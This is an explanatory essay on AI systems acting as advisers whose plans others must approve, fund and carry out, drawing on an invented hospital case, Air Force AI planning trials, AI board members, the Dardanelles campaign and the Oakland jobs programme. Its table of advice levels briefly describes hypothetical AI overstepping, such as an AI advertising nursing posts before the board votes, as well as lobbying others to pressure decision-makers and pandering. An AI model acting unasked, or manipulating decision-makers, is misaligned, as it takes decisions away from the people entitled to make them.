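# AI advisers and plans that others must fund and carry out

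## Advisers without command, and AI in that position

An adviser recommends a course of action, and somebody else decides whether to take it. In large organisations, a third party often has to carry it out. Armies built this separation into their structure. Staff officers gather information, plan and advise, while line officers give orders and are responsible for the results. In businesses, which adopted these terms, the people who run production and sales hold line positions. Lawyers, accountants and personnel specialists hold staff positions and usually cannot tell a factory manager what to do.

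Staffs exist because one person cannot take in everything a large decision requires. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes how armies divide this work among many officers, each of whom understands part of the situation and passes judgments up to the commander. The U.S. Army's *FM 101-5* (1997), a manual for headquarters staff, lists advising the commander, keeping estimates up to date and making recommendations among the duties of all staff officers.

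An adviser who is good at choosing a plan may have no say over the people, money and timing it needs. A plan that would have worked in full can do harm when others carry out half of it, as in the Dardanelles campaign of 1915. AI systems now do a growing share of staff work, and they can produce a plan in seconds, but they have no budget or rank. Should an AI system in that position argue strongly for a plan, and if so, how?

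### A hospital case

In an invented example, patients at a hospital wait an average of six hours in the emergency department for a bed. The hospital uses an AI system to study the problem, which recommends merging two surgical wards into one short-stay unit. The merger needs 14 more nurses, £2 million in the first year and a start before winter. Only the hospital's board can approve the staff, money and start date.

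The system estimates that the average wait would fall to four hours if the board grants everything. If the board approves the merger but pays for only half the nurses, the new unit would open short of staff and the wait would rise to seven hours. Under a smaller plan, the wards would use their current staff to discharge patients in the morning instead of the afternoon, which would bring the wait down to five and a half hours.

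The merger is better on paper, but whether the system should recommend it depends on how likely the board is to fund it fully. Suppose the board will approve the merger if the system recommends it, and let *p* be the probability that full funding follows. The expected wait under the merger is then 4*p* + 7(1 − *p*) hours, which is less than five and a half only if *p* is greater than one half. A stronger argument from the system does not necessarily help. If it persuades the board to approve the merger but not to fund it fully, it makes the seven-hour wait more likely.

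An adviser, whether a person or an AI system, recommends a course of action but does not decide on it or command others to carry it out. Here the AI system is the adviser. The board is the decision-maker, with the right to accept, change or refuse the recommendation. The ward managers and nurses who would have to make the new unit work are the executors. In the older vocabulary, the system does staff work and the ward managers are in the line.

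### How far an adviser can push

Advice comes in different strengths. The table sets out six levels, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Level | What the adviser does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts | Reports the situation and stops there | Shows the board where patients queue and for how long |
| List options | Sets out possible plans with their costs and effects, unranked | Puts the merger and the morning discharges side by side |
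| Recommend one | States which option is best, with reasons | Tells the board that the merger is best, and why |
| Urge it | Presses the decision-maker, answers objections and comes back to the subject | Warns the board what a delay will cost and raises the merger again at the next meeting |
| Campaign for it | Works on other people whose support would move the decision-maker | Writes briefings for the surgeons and the finance director so that they will press the board |
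| Act on it unasked | Begins to carry out the plan without permission | Advertises the nursing posts before the board has voted |

Championing a plan consists of urging and campaigning for it, which means pressing for its adoption repeatedly and with effort, beyond stating that it is best. An adviser that acts without being asked is no longer advising, and AI developers restrict such action in the rules they publish for their models.

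The weaker levels allow an adviser more influence than they seem to. Whoever draws up a list of options also decides what to leave off it. An adviser that lists its favourite option beside two hopeless alternatives has in effect recommended it without having to give a reason.

There are three main answers to how far up this scale an adviser should go when others control the execution. The most cautious is to offer only options. The hospital's board knows things that may be missing from the system's data, such as a coming budget cut or a dispute with the nurses' union, and the board will have to answer for what happens. The drawback is that the board may never learn which plan the evidence favours, which is probably the most useful information the system could provide.

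A bolder adviser would argue hard for the best plan, because organisations tend to leave things as they are and may drop a good plan that nobody presses. On this view, the system should make the strongest honest case for the merger and leave the funding to those responsible for it. If the board then pays for only half the nurses, the board is at fault, but patients still wait seven hours.

An adviser can also make the strength of its recommendation depend on how the plan will be carried out. The system would press for the merger if full funding looked likely, name the nurses as a condition of its support, and otherwise recommend the morning discharges. The adviser then has to predict the board's behaviour as well as the flow of patients. It also becomes easier for the adviser to pander, recommending what is likely to be accepted instead of what it believes is best. An adviser that drops the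 merger because the money will not come can write the same memo as one that drops it because the board would dislike hearing about it.

### AI systems that already do staff work

A US Air Force unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada has measured how AI performs in a staff role. In September 2025 the unit hosted the third in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the Air Force's own account. Six industry teams and one team from the unit built software to generate courses of action, the military term for proposed sequences of steps to achieve what the commander intends. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part.

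The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Human planners typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these counted as viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard. Richards and Arrington explain that "viable" here means roughly that the plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces.

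Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team responsible for the experiment, set out several caveats to these numbers in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The 97 percent figure comes from a single vendor. The humans and the software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, but that vendor's developers first normalised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages into a form their software could use.

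The organisers deliberately made conditions hard for the human planners, who had one hour for problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare. Most of the planners had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48 percent is therefore a poor guide to how well an experienced joint staff would do on familiar problems. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans either percentage is based on.

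The two-week sprint took place entirely in simulation, and organisers entered the effects of weather by hand. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs to Henley as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in his team's framework.

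Clean data seems to matter a great deal. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that in an earlier experiment by the same Air Force team, an algorithm took 10 seconds to do a task that took a human 16 minutes, but some of its plans called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. The 97 percent figure does show that a well-prepared tool can keep to a long list of stated constraints quickly and with few errors.

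The most important limit for the hospital's problem is that the evaluators judged proposals and nobody carried the plans out. In Henley's account, Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that can approach a target from several directions, each of which requires different support from refuelling aircraft, surveillance, cyber units and forces that suppress air defences. Other people may command all of these. A plan can be consistent with every figure for fuel and range and still fail because another headquarters does not release its tankers.

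In May 2026 the Air Force ran a follow-up that chained together three kinds of tool: one to identify what had appeared on the battlefield, one to match it with available forces and one to generate courses of action. A captain who took part reported finishing five or six taskings in the time one used to take. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026), Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation. He compared the battle manager to a good staff officer, who packages options for the general, and said he wants computers to do that packaging.

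This kind of "menu", as Ohlund calls it, is at the second level of the table. Some of the software has already gone a step further. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that in an earlier sprint, two vendors' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and ranked them by the commander's intent. With about 300 solutions to each problem, a commander can hardly read past the top of the list, so the ranking serves largely as a recommendation.

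The Pentagon has since moved from trials to a programme. MeriTalk reports that on June 25, 2026, the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network, a set of human-supervised AI agents that support operational planning and targeting. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. According to the release, the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The release contains no test results, so it shows what role the Pentagon has assigned to AI but not how well AI performs it.

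Staff work continues after the options reach the general. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) divides it into five stages: a requirement arises, someone assigns the work, an officer analyses the problem, the officer produces a paper or briefing, and the staff follow the matter through to completion, which is the implementation stage. The Air Force trials measured analysis and its product. Richards and Arrington would draw the line for AI at about the same place. They want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and to leave largely intact the part that coordinates and answers for it.

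Company boards offer a civilian parallel. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its boardroom. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyse matters before high-level meetings. Other boards ask AI for something closer to urging. At one company that makes many acquisitions, a director has the AI argue against every deal. Because it would argue against a good deal too, the directors know that its vehemence doesn't show how bad a particular deal is.

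Governments have disagreed about whether such a system should stay an adviser. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund went further and gave an AI board member called SKAI a vote, so SKAI takes part in the board's decisions rather than only advising on them. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law, and that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

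Hospitals, too, have begun to use AI for the kind of question in the invented case. Cleveland Clinic's *How AI assists with staffing, scheduling and once-tedious tasks* describes tools that show nurse managers how many beds are free and how many nurses each unit has, and another that suggests ways to use operating rooms better. Varghese (2026), in *The CARE Framework*, collects reports of faster bed assignment and better staffing forecasts after hospitals set up AI command centres. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the AI. *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS*, an evaluation at one British hospital, found strong positive evidence in observations and staff interviews, but could not attribute the results to the centre because the pandemic had changed so much at the same time.

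### Planning agents whose plans other agents carry out

Apart from SKAI, which has a vote of its own, these AI systems give their output to people, who can ignore it. In a different arrangement, one AI agent makes a plan and hands the steps to other AI agents, which carry them out. The US Army's cyber command is moving toward this arrangement. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that a task force there has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, including network analysts and analytic support.

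A planning agent of this sort has little need to champion its plan to the other agents if it can assign them tasks, because that gives it something close to a line officer's command over them. Its plans can still fail if an agent lacks the skill or access for its step, but the planner can often check for this in advance by giving the agent a trial task. An adviser can't test a hospital board this way. The board has other claims on its money, may change its mind, and is entitled to refuse.

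Many real systems will command some parts of a plan and advise on others. Suppose the hospital's AI system directs a group of scheduling agents that rebook patients' appointments, so it commands that part of the plan. If the new timetable also requires two more nurses on the evening shift, the system has to ask the board for them, and it is an adviser for that request.

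## Finding out who controls the people, money and timing

Before arguing for a plan, an adviser can list every resource and permission the plan needs. For each one, it can record who holds it, whether that person has agreed to provide it, and whether they can take it back. At the start, the list for the hospital merger might look like this.

| What the merger needs | Who holds it | Agreed? | Can they take it back? |
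|---|---|---|---|
| 14 more nurses | The board approves the posts; the nursing director has to fill them | No | Yes, through a hiring freeze |
| £2 million in the first year | The board, on the finance director's advice | No | Yes, at any budget review |
| A start before winter | The board | No | Yes, by postponing it |
| Operations rescheduled to suit the new unit | The surgeons | Nobody has asked them | Yes, by keeping to their old schedules |

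The last row is the easiest to miss. The board can approve the merger, but it cannot make the unit work if the surgeons keep operating as before. Organisation charts rarely show who can stop a plan without having a vote on it, so an AI system that works only from documents has to ask about these people.

"Agreed" should mean that the person who holds the resource has promised a definite amount by a definite date. A finance director who supports the merger in principle has not yet promised to pay for any nurses. The entry also stays at "no" if the person who holds the resource has said nothing, or if a ward manager reports that the money is coming but the board has not confirmed it.

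The last column matters most just before a step that is hard to reverse. Once the hospital has closed the two old wards, a hiring freeze does far more damage than it would have a month earlier. The adviser therefore needs to know which promises could still be withdrawn on the day the wards close.

### Why armies kept advice and command apart

Advisers lack control over resources partly by design. After Napoleon's army crushed Prussia's in 1806, the reformers around General Gerhard von Scharnhorst developed a system that put trained staff officers beside the commanders. Many commanders owed their posts to birth or seniority, and the king could not easily replace them all with trained professionals. The troops still took their orders from the commander, who now had help with maps, roads and supplies.

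Helmuth von Moltke led the General Staff from 1857, and under him the system became a model for other countries. Each corps and army had its own chief of staff, who prepared plans and told the commander frankly what he thought of them. Once the commander had decided, the chief of staff turned the decision into orders, whether or not he had argued for it. He also had a professional channel to the General Staff in Berlin, which gave his advice more weight than his rank alone would have. Staff officers periodically served with the troops, so they knew something of the units whose movements they planned.

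In practice a staff officer could come close to commanding. At the battle of Ligny in June 1815, the Prussian commander, Blücher, was missing after his horse fell on him. His chief of staff, Gneisenau, ordered the retreat towards Wavre, from which the army could march to Waterloo two days later. In September 1914 the German high command sent a lieutenant colonel, Richard Hentsch, to visit its armies near the Marne. Hentsch commanded no troops, but his visit led to the retreat of the German right wing, and historians still argue whether he exceeded his instructions.

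Businesses often had trouble with the division between staff and line. The sociologist Melville Dalton studied three American industrial plants, largely from the inside, for *Conflicts Between Staff and Line Managerial Officers* (1950). Staff specialists tended to be younger and better educated than the line managers they advised, and they wanted to prove their worth by introducing new methods. Line managers often took a proposed improvement as criticism of how they ran things, and feared that accepting it would weaken their authority.

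Dalton found that line managers usually had more power than staff specialists, because the specialists needed senior line managers' approval to be promoted. Some specialists overlooked breaches of the rules to stay on good terms with line managers. An AI adviser has no career to protect, so this pressure may affect it less, but a ward manager can still resent a plan that implies the ward has been run badly.

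Three plants are too few to show how common such conflict is. *Line and Staff Conflicts* (1969), by James Belasco and Joseph Alutto, gave evidence that it may be milder than Dalton's account suggests. An adviser drawing up the list should therefore find out how the particular managers see the plan rather than assume they will resist it.

### Formal and real authority

An adviser with no right to decide can still greatly influence decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, explains how by distinguishing formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided.

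In their model, a decision-maker and an adviser face several possible projects that look alike until somebody studies them. Some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The decision-maker has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the adviser has probability *e*.

An informed decision-maker picks the option it prefers, whatever the adviser proposes. If only the adviser is informed, the decision-maker accepts the adviser's proposal, provided that their interests overlap enough to make it better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The adviser's proposal therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the decision-maker is informed and *e* is the probability that the adviser is.

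Suppose *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.8. The proposal determines the outcome with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The decision-maker makes its own choice in 30 percent of cases, and the remaining 14 percent end with no project. Suppose a better AI system then raises *e* to 0.95, while the decision-maker studies less and *E* falls to 0.1. The probability that the proposal determines the outcome rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, although the decision-maker keeps all of its formal authority.

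The model also explains why the decision-maker might study less when its adviser is well informed. Let *B* be the decision-maker's gain from its own favourite project, and let *α* be the fraction of that gain it can expect from the adviser's favourite. Its expected gain, before the cost of studying, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. Raising *E* therefore adds *B*(1 − *αe*) per unit of *E*. If *α* is 0.8, this benefit falls from 0.36*B* to 0.24*B* as *e* rises from 0.8 to 0.95.

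In this formula, the adviser has no control over execution. Suppose the hospital's board fully funds only 40 percent of the plans it approves, however good the adviser is. When the adviser's real authority rises from 0.56 to 0.855, the probability that the board adopts the adviser's proposal and fully funds it rises from about 22 to 34 percent, while the probability that it adopts the proposal but underfunds it rises from about 34 to 51 percent.

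At that rate of funding, the expected wait would be 5.8 hours with the merger and 5.5 hours with the morning discharges. An AI system that modeled patient flow perfectly but left out the funding problem would wrongly recommend the merger, and a board that trusted the system more would make this mistake more often.

### The Dardanelles in 1915

Britain's attempt to capture the Dardanelles in 1915 shows what can happen when a forceful advocate depends on resources that other people control. The Dardanelles is a narrow strait leading from the Aegean Sea towards Constantinople (now Istanbul), then the capital of the Ottoman Empire. The empire had joined the First World War on Germany's side in the autumn of 1914. Winston Churchill, who as First Lord of the Admiralty was the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, hoped that a fleet could pass through the strait, threaten the capital and force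 the Ottomans out of the war. This would also reopen a sea route to Russia.

Churchill knew early on that the plan needed an army. In September 1914 the War Office and the Admiralty examined whether troops could seize the Gallipoli peninsula, on the western side of the strait. According to *The Gallipoli Campaign* (Adams, 2015), Major General Charles Callwell, the army's director of military operations, thought it would take at least 60,000 men with strong siege artillery. Churchill wrote of 50,000, and hoped that Greece or Russia would supply them, according to his official biographer (Gilbert, 2005).

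Lord Kitchener, the Secretary of State for War, controlled the British army. The Spectator (1915) reported that Churchill later told Parliament that he had offered Kitchener transport ships for 40,000 troops in November 1914, but that no army was available.

In early January 1915, Russia asked Britain for a show of force to draw Ottoman troops away from the Caucasus. Kitchener still had no men to spare. Churchill then asked Vice-Admiral Sackville Carden, who commanded the squadron off the strait, whether ships alone could force it. Carden replied that they could not rush it but that it "might be forced by extended operations with a large number of ships". He planned to destroy the forts in stages and clear the mines between them.

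The decision was up to the War Council, a small group of ministers under the prime minister, Herbert Asquith. On 13 January it told the Admiralty to prepare to "bombard and take the Gallipoli peninsula, with Constantinople as its objective". Adams points out that ships cannot take and occupy land. The Council gave its final approval on 28 January. The table below shows how a list drawn up that evening would have looked, with a last column added for what followed.

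| What the plan needed | Who held it | Agreed on 28 January? | Could they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to attack | The War Council | Yes | Yes; Kitchener had assured members that they could call the attack off |
| Battleships | The Admiralty, where Churchill was minister and Admiral Lord Fisher was the navy's professional head | Yes, though Fisher was reluctant | Yes; Fisher resigned in May |
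| Mine clearance | Fishing trawlers with civilian crews | In general terms | Yes, by turning back under fire |
| Troops to hold the shore | Kitchener | No | He agreed in February, withdrew a division four days later and released it in March |
| Willingness to continue after losses | The admiral at the strait | In general terms | Yes; he broke off the attack on 18 March |

Churchill's office gave him less power to carry out the plan than it might seem. Hansard, the official record of debates, records him telling the House of Commons in March 1917, "The First Sea Lord moves the Fleet. No one else moves it." That was Fisher's post. Churchill was defending himself after a failure and had reason to stress how much depended on others. He had started the planning with his telegram to Carden, and he pressed hard for Fisher's consent. But he had no comparable influence over the army.

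The troops were the least dependable item on the list. On 16 February the War Council decided to send the 29th Division, a new formation of regular army units that had not yet trained together, along with other troops. Kitchener countermanded the order on 20 February, the day after the main naval bombardment had begun. According to a passage from the official inquiry, read out in the Commons and recorded in Hansard, Kitchener's secretary told the director of naval transports that the ships would not be needed. Nobody informed Churchill. By the time Kitchener released the division on 10 March, the Ottomans had had three weeks to strengthen their defences.

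Asquith told the Commons that he had strongly urged Kitchener to send the division, but that it would have been "monstrous" for civilians to overrule Kitchener, who might have resigned. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the War Council had formal authority over the army and Kitchener had most of the real authority. Dunlop adds in *Gallipoli 1915* that Kitchener kept even the head of the army's General Staff uninformed, so ministers had little independent advice with which to question him.

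Kitchener's refusal in January was also less firm than it looked. A 1917 summary in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, reports the inquiry's view that a proper investigation would have found troops available. Asquith answered that ministers had spent most of three days reviewing the country's military resources. Whoever was right, Kitchener was able to assign about 75,000 men by mid-March. An adviser that meets a refusal should ask the reasons for it and when the answer might change.

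The naval planners also knew that they might need troops. Admiral Sir Henry Jackson, who advised the Admiralty on the operation, finished a memorandum on 15 February that examined every gun and fort in the strait. He ended it with a warning that strong landing forces should be at hand, with transports ready to enter as soon as the forts fell. Churchill told the Commons that the Admiralty had met all these conditions, and quoted a note of 11 March in which Jackson wrote that ample military forces were now ready.

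The dates weaken Churchill's case on this point. The bombardment had been under way for almost three weeks when Jackson wrote that note. Kitchener had withheld the 29th Division for most of that time, and on 5 March General William Birdwood, whom Kitchener had sent to assess the position, reported that the force then on offer was too small. Jackson had no power over troops, so his condition protected the plan only if someone with that power accepted it. American planners met the same difficulty at the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

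On 18 March the fleet made its largest attack. Three battleships sank after striking mines, and three more ships suffered serious damage. Rear Admiral John de Robeck, who had just replaced the sick Carden, had assured Churchill that he fully agreed with the plan. He broke off the attack and would not try again with ships alone. Fisher refused to press him, and Churchill could not continue without the two admirals.

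The plan then became an invasion, though the War Council never properly decided on one and did not meet between 19 March and 14 May. "We drifted into the big military attack," Callwell told the inquiry, as Dunlop reports. Kitchener had said in January that taking the peninsula would need 150,000 men, but he now assigned half that number. He put General Sir Ian Hamilton in charge of the land force, and nobody commanded both that force and the fleet.

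The troops landed on 25 April and never advanced far from the beaches. The last of them left in January 1916. Adams puts British, French, Australian and New Zealand casualties at 130,000, while Dunlop says more than half of the 500,000 Allied troops who served there died or were wounded.

### What silence meant

Fisher, the First Sea Lord, had disliked the Dardanelles plan from early on. He wanted to use the navy in the Baltic. On the morning of 28 January he told Asquith and Churchill that he opposed the operation, but he did not argue his case at the War Council that day. He nearly resigned, but Kitchener persuaded him to stay, and Churchill then got his consent in a private meeting.

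Fisher went on to support the operation in his executive work, and had already suggested sending the navy's newest battleship, *Queen Elizabeth*. He resigned in May 1915, too late to stop the landings. The army was already ashore and the fleet was committed to supporting it. But his resignation ended Churchill's control of the navy. According to the International Churchill Society, the Conservative leader, Andrew Bonar Law, threatened an all-out attack on the government unless Churchill went. Asquith formed a coalition and removed Churchill from the Admiralty.

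Parliament set up the Dardanelles Commission in 1916 to investigate, and its first report appeared the next year. Witnesses disagreed about what the admirals' silence had meant. According to another newspaper report in Papers Past, Fisher described himself and his colleagues as "experts, who only opened our mouths when told". Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister who sat on the Council, took an expert's silence as agreement. Churchill said that his naval colleagues knew they had the right to contradict him.

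The Commission concluded that the naval advisers should have said so if they thought the project impracticable, whether or not anyone asked them. According to a third report in Papers Past, it also found that Churchill first, then Asquith, then the other members of the War Council should have insisted on a clear expert opinion. The International Churchill Society records that Andrew Fisher, the Australian member of the Commission, dissented from the rule about advisers. He thought that a department's adviser should speak through his minister unless the council asked for his view.

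Andrew Fisher's rule has a practical justification, since a minister can hardly run a department whose officials argue against him in front of his colleagues. But it works only if the minister passes on objections to his own plan. At the War Council, Churchill was the plan's main advocate, and the admirals' doubts had to go through him. Under the Commission's two duties, the Council could have learned of those doubts even if one side had stayed quiet.

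The strength of the doubts is harder to establish. The Commission decided that Churchill had relied on "a certain amount of half-hearted and hesitating expert opinion". Bell (2017) went through the admirals' sworn testimony and found this unfair. Vice-Admiral Henry Oliver, chief of the Admiralty's war staff, accepted responsibility for the plan. Sir Arthur Wilson had thought it might succeed, and Fisher said he had not objected to trying the experiment. Even Jackson, who told the Commission he had always opposed an attack without an army, had recommended Carden's gradual plan in writing on 15 January.

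This evidence also has weaknesses. Bell notes that Churchill and Fisher coordinated their testimony. Kitchener had died in 1916 and could not give his side. *The first report of the Dardanelles Commission and the miswriting of history* (Brucker, 1995) warns that the Commission lacked documents and that the government censored its report. Still, it is reasonably clear that Fisher objected mainly to where the ships would be used, and that most of the other admirals thought a gradual attack was worth trying if they could break it off.

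Churchill gave the Commons a useful test of whether experts have really agreed. He asked whether they had put their opinion into a detailed plan, and whether they were willing to carry it out. The navy passed on both counts, since Oliver had written the orders and Fisher had undertaken the operation. The army did not pass, and according to Dunlop its General Staff learned only on 11 March that anyone was considering major land operations. The test therefore supports Churchill's case about the admirals, but it also shows that the plan as a whole lacked the army's agreement.

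### A sound idea or missing means

Churchill came to blame his own lack of authority. In a 1923 account, part of which survives in Papers Past, he complained of divided opinion in the Cabinet and regretted that the prime minister had lacked "plenary authority", or full power to decide. In *Their Finest Hour* (1949), the second volume of his memoirs of the Second World War, he wrote that he had been ruined for a time in 1915 through trying to carry out "a major and cardinal operation of war from a subordinate position", and that such ventures were unwise.

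In 1940 Churchill acted on that lesson by becoming minister of defence as well as prime minister, so that he could direct the army and navy together. McKay (2015), in *The Dardanelles in 1915 and Italy in 1943*, sees this as a cure for the loose committee government of 1915. But having command did not settle whether his strategy was good. According to the New York Review of Books, the historian Tuvia Ben-Moshe judged Churchill's strategy to be consistent across both wars and "also consistently wrong". Giving a planner command removes one reason for failure, but it also leaves fewer people who might stop a bad plan.

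Many military writers have shared Churchill's view that the idea itself was good. Mason (1994), in *Operational Aspects of the Dardanelles Campaign, 1915*, quotes the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart, who called it a "sound and far-sighted conception" ruined in execution. McKay makes a similar case and points out that Churchill advocated the later operation but had no power to direct it. Some evidence supports them. Dunlop reports that the defenders were almost out of ammunition after 18 March, and thinks the fleet might have broken through if it had returned quickly. The fleet was also low on ammunition.

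But getting through the strait would not have been enough. Vice-Admiral Sir John Duckworth had taken a British fleet through in 1807. *The Results Would Justify Severe Loss* (Hines, 2010) describes how he reached the Sea of Marmara without troops, failed to frighten the Ottomans into surrender and had to hurry back before they could trap him. Duckworth later wrote that forcing the passage without a land force would be a "wanton sacrifice" of the ships. In 1915 a fleet off Constantinople would again have depended on a supply route that enemy guns could threaten from both shores.

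Adams concludes that the resources never matched the goals. A reviewer in the London Review of Books goes further, arguing that success would have been extremely unlikely even with better planning and command. Mobile howitzers protected the minefields, the hills favoured the defenders, and the Ottomans could bring in reinforcements. The reviewer also doubts the value of winning, because the Allies had few weapons to spare for Russia in 1915 even if the sea route had been open.

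Bell's book on the campaign reaches no simple verdict, according to the Washington Examiner's review, *Winston’s Folly* (2017). Nobody can know what 150,000 troops landing by surprise would have achieved. But Adams has the better argument about the plan that the War Council approved on 28 January. The plan aimed to take a peninsula and a capital, and the only man who could provide an army had refused. Calling this a failure of execution makes the idea seem better than it was, because the plan included no means of holding the ground to be taken.

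The Council had a smaller option that day. Russia had asked only for a demonstration, and the Admiralty could have staged one using ships it already controlled, then withdrawn them. Even that would have needed Fisher's cooperation, but it would not have depended on troops that Kitchener had not promised.

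## Estimating how well the plan will be carried out

Once an adviser knows who holds each resource, it has to estimate how likely those people are to deliver, and what would happen if some do not. Analysts long neglected this step. Quade (1980), in *Implementation*, traces the neglect to the armies and industrial firms where most early analysts worked. Managers in those organisations had strong authority and could usually make people carry out a decision. The analysts' main difficulty was getting managers to accept their work, so they came to count a plan as implemented once a manager had accepted it.

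When analysts turned to housing, health and education, they met many more people who could delay or change a plan after its approval. Quade gives the example of a city that chooses a subway over better buses, streetcars or an elevated railway. A study can show that the subway is best without settling which street corner the station near city hall should stand on. When someone later chooses the corner, the merchants at the losing one will protest. If the transport authority has run only buses, it will also need new managers and engineers. Quade concludes that an analyst who designs a plan shares responsibility if its execution fails, and should study how it would be carried out before the decision.

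### The Oakland jobs programme

*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984, first published in 1973) is the classic study of such a failure. It follows the US Economic Development Administration's attempt to create jobs in Oakland, California, for the long-term unemployed, most of whom belonged to racial minorities. In 1966 the agency had about $23 million for public works in the city and expected 3,000 jobs to result.

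Much of the money was for an aircraft maintenance hangar. The Port of Oakland, a local public body, would build it and lease it to World Airways. In return, the airline would hire unemployed local people, and a training programme would prepare them for the skilled work.

O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, notes that when the plan began, the money was already available, local organisations seemed to support it and there was little open conflict. But by the end of 1971 the agency had spent only about $10 million, and the projects had produced fewer than 100 jobs, few of which went to the long-term unemployed. The port did not commission the architects' plans for the hangar until the middle of that year.

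Pressman and Wildavsky described the causes, in a passage O'Toole quotes, as "of a prosaic and everyday character". They had looked for a villain or a crisis and found neither. The agency wanted the right to reclaim its money if World failed to hire enough people. World refused, and after long negotiations it agreed only to submit a hiring plan. In 1968 the port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than planned and asked the agency to pay the difference. The agency used the request to press World harder on hiring, then turned the port down in early 1969. Construction did not go forward in the meantime.

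The training programme needed approval from World, the agency, two federal departments and a California state department. After almost two years of reviews, one of the federal departments vetoed it. World then withdrew its hiring plan and offered another that promised fewer jobs for minorities.

Most of these organisations could agree with the goal and still slow the work down, because they had other commitments, their own rules and less reason to hurry. In 1966, almost all of them would have told an adviser that they supported jobs for Oakland. The adviser would have learned more by asking what each would do if the hangar ran over budget.

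Pressman and Wildavsky also criticised the idea behind the programme. The agency subsidised buildings and equipment in the hope that employers would then hire the right people, but Pressman and Wildavsky thought it would have been more direct to subsidise the wages of the people employers hired. If they were right, a hangar finished on time might still have produced too few jobs for the long-term unemployed.

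### Multiplying the agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the Oakland programme needed, and showed how quickly the chance of success shrinks when a plan needs all of them. If the agreements are independent and each has probability *q* of holding, the probability that all *n* hold is *qⁿ*.

If *q* is 95 percent, the chance that all 70 agreements hold is about 3 percent, and it has already fallen below half by the fourteenth agreement. If *q* is 99 percent, the chance that all 70 hold is still only about 49 percent. On these figures it would be surprising if any federal programme worked, a point made jokingly in the book's long subtitle.

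Many federal programmes do work, so something in the calculation must be wrong or at least unusual. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the model's probabilities, because nobody had measured how often organisations in such programmes agree. He also concluded that the model fits only one special case of how organisations carry out a policy.

The calculation assumes that each organisation has only one chance to agree, that every agreement is essential, and that one agreement does not influence the next. An adviser can check whether these assumptions hold for its own plan.

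Elinor Bowen relaxed these assumptions in a 1982 paper. Her most important change was to let people ask again after a refusal, as they usually do. If the second request also has a 95 percent chance of succeeding, both requests fail only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time. The chance of agreement at each point rises to 99.75 percent, and the chance of agreement at all 70 rises to about 84 percent.

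She considered three other tactics. Someone running a programme can package several agreements into one, start a bandwagon so that early agreements make later ones more likely, or reduce the plan so that it needs fewer agreements. The table shows all four tactics, starting from a 95 percent chance. The numbers in the last three rows are only illustrations.

| Tactic | Calculation | Chance that all agreements hold |
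|---|---|---|
| None: one attempt at each of 70 agreements | 0.95⁷⁰ | 3% |
| Persistence: one retry wherever somebody refuses | 0.9975⁷⁰ | 84% |
| Packaging: ten bundles of seven agreements | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |
| Bandwagon: after the first ten agreements, the other 60 have a 99.5 percent chance each | 0.95¹⁰ × 0.995⁶⁰ | 44% |
| Reduction: a smaller plan that needs 20 agreements | 0.95²⁰ | 36% |

Bowen's correction raises the chance of success to 84 percent, but it assumes that a second request is as likely to succeed as the first. A department that vetoes a training programme after two years of talks is unlikely to change its mind just because it is asked again. If only half of the organisations that refuse once would agree the second time, the chance of agreement at each point is 97.5 percent, and the chance of agreement at all 70 points falls to about 17 percent.

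Persistence also takes time. If a plan needs 70 agreements and each has a 95 percent chance of being given at the first request, an average of 3.5 will be refused at first. If each retry takes two months and the programme has to wait for each one, the retries add seven months on average. This might not matter to a programme with six years to run, but a hospital that has to open a unit before winter could miss its date.

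Packaging agreements together also has a drawback, because somebody who dislikes one item can hold up all the others. A bundle of seven agreements has a 95 percent chance only if the people involved find it as easy to accept as a single request. In Oakland, the agency tied the port's request for extra money to its dispute with World over hiring, and each disagreement prolonged the other.

### Putting numbers on the hospital merger

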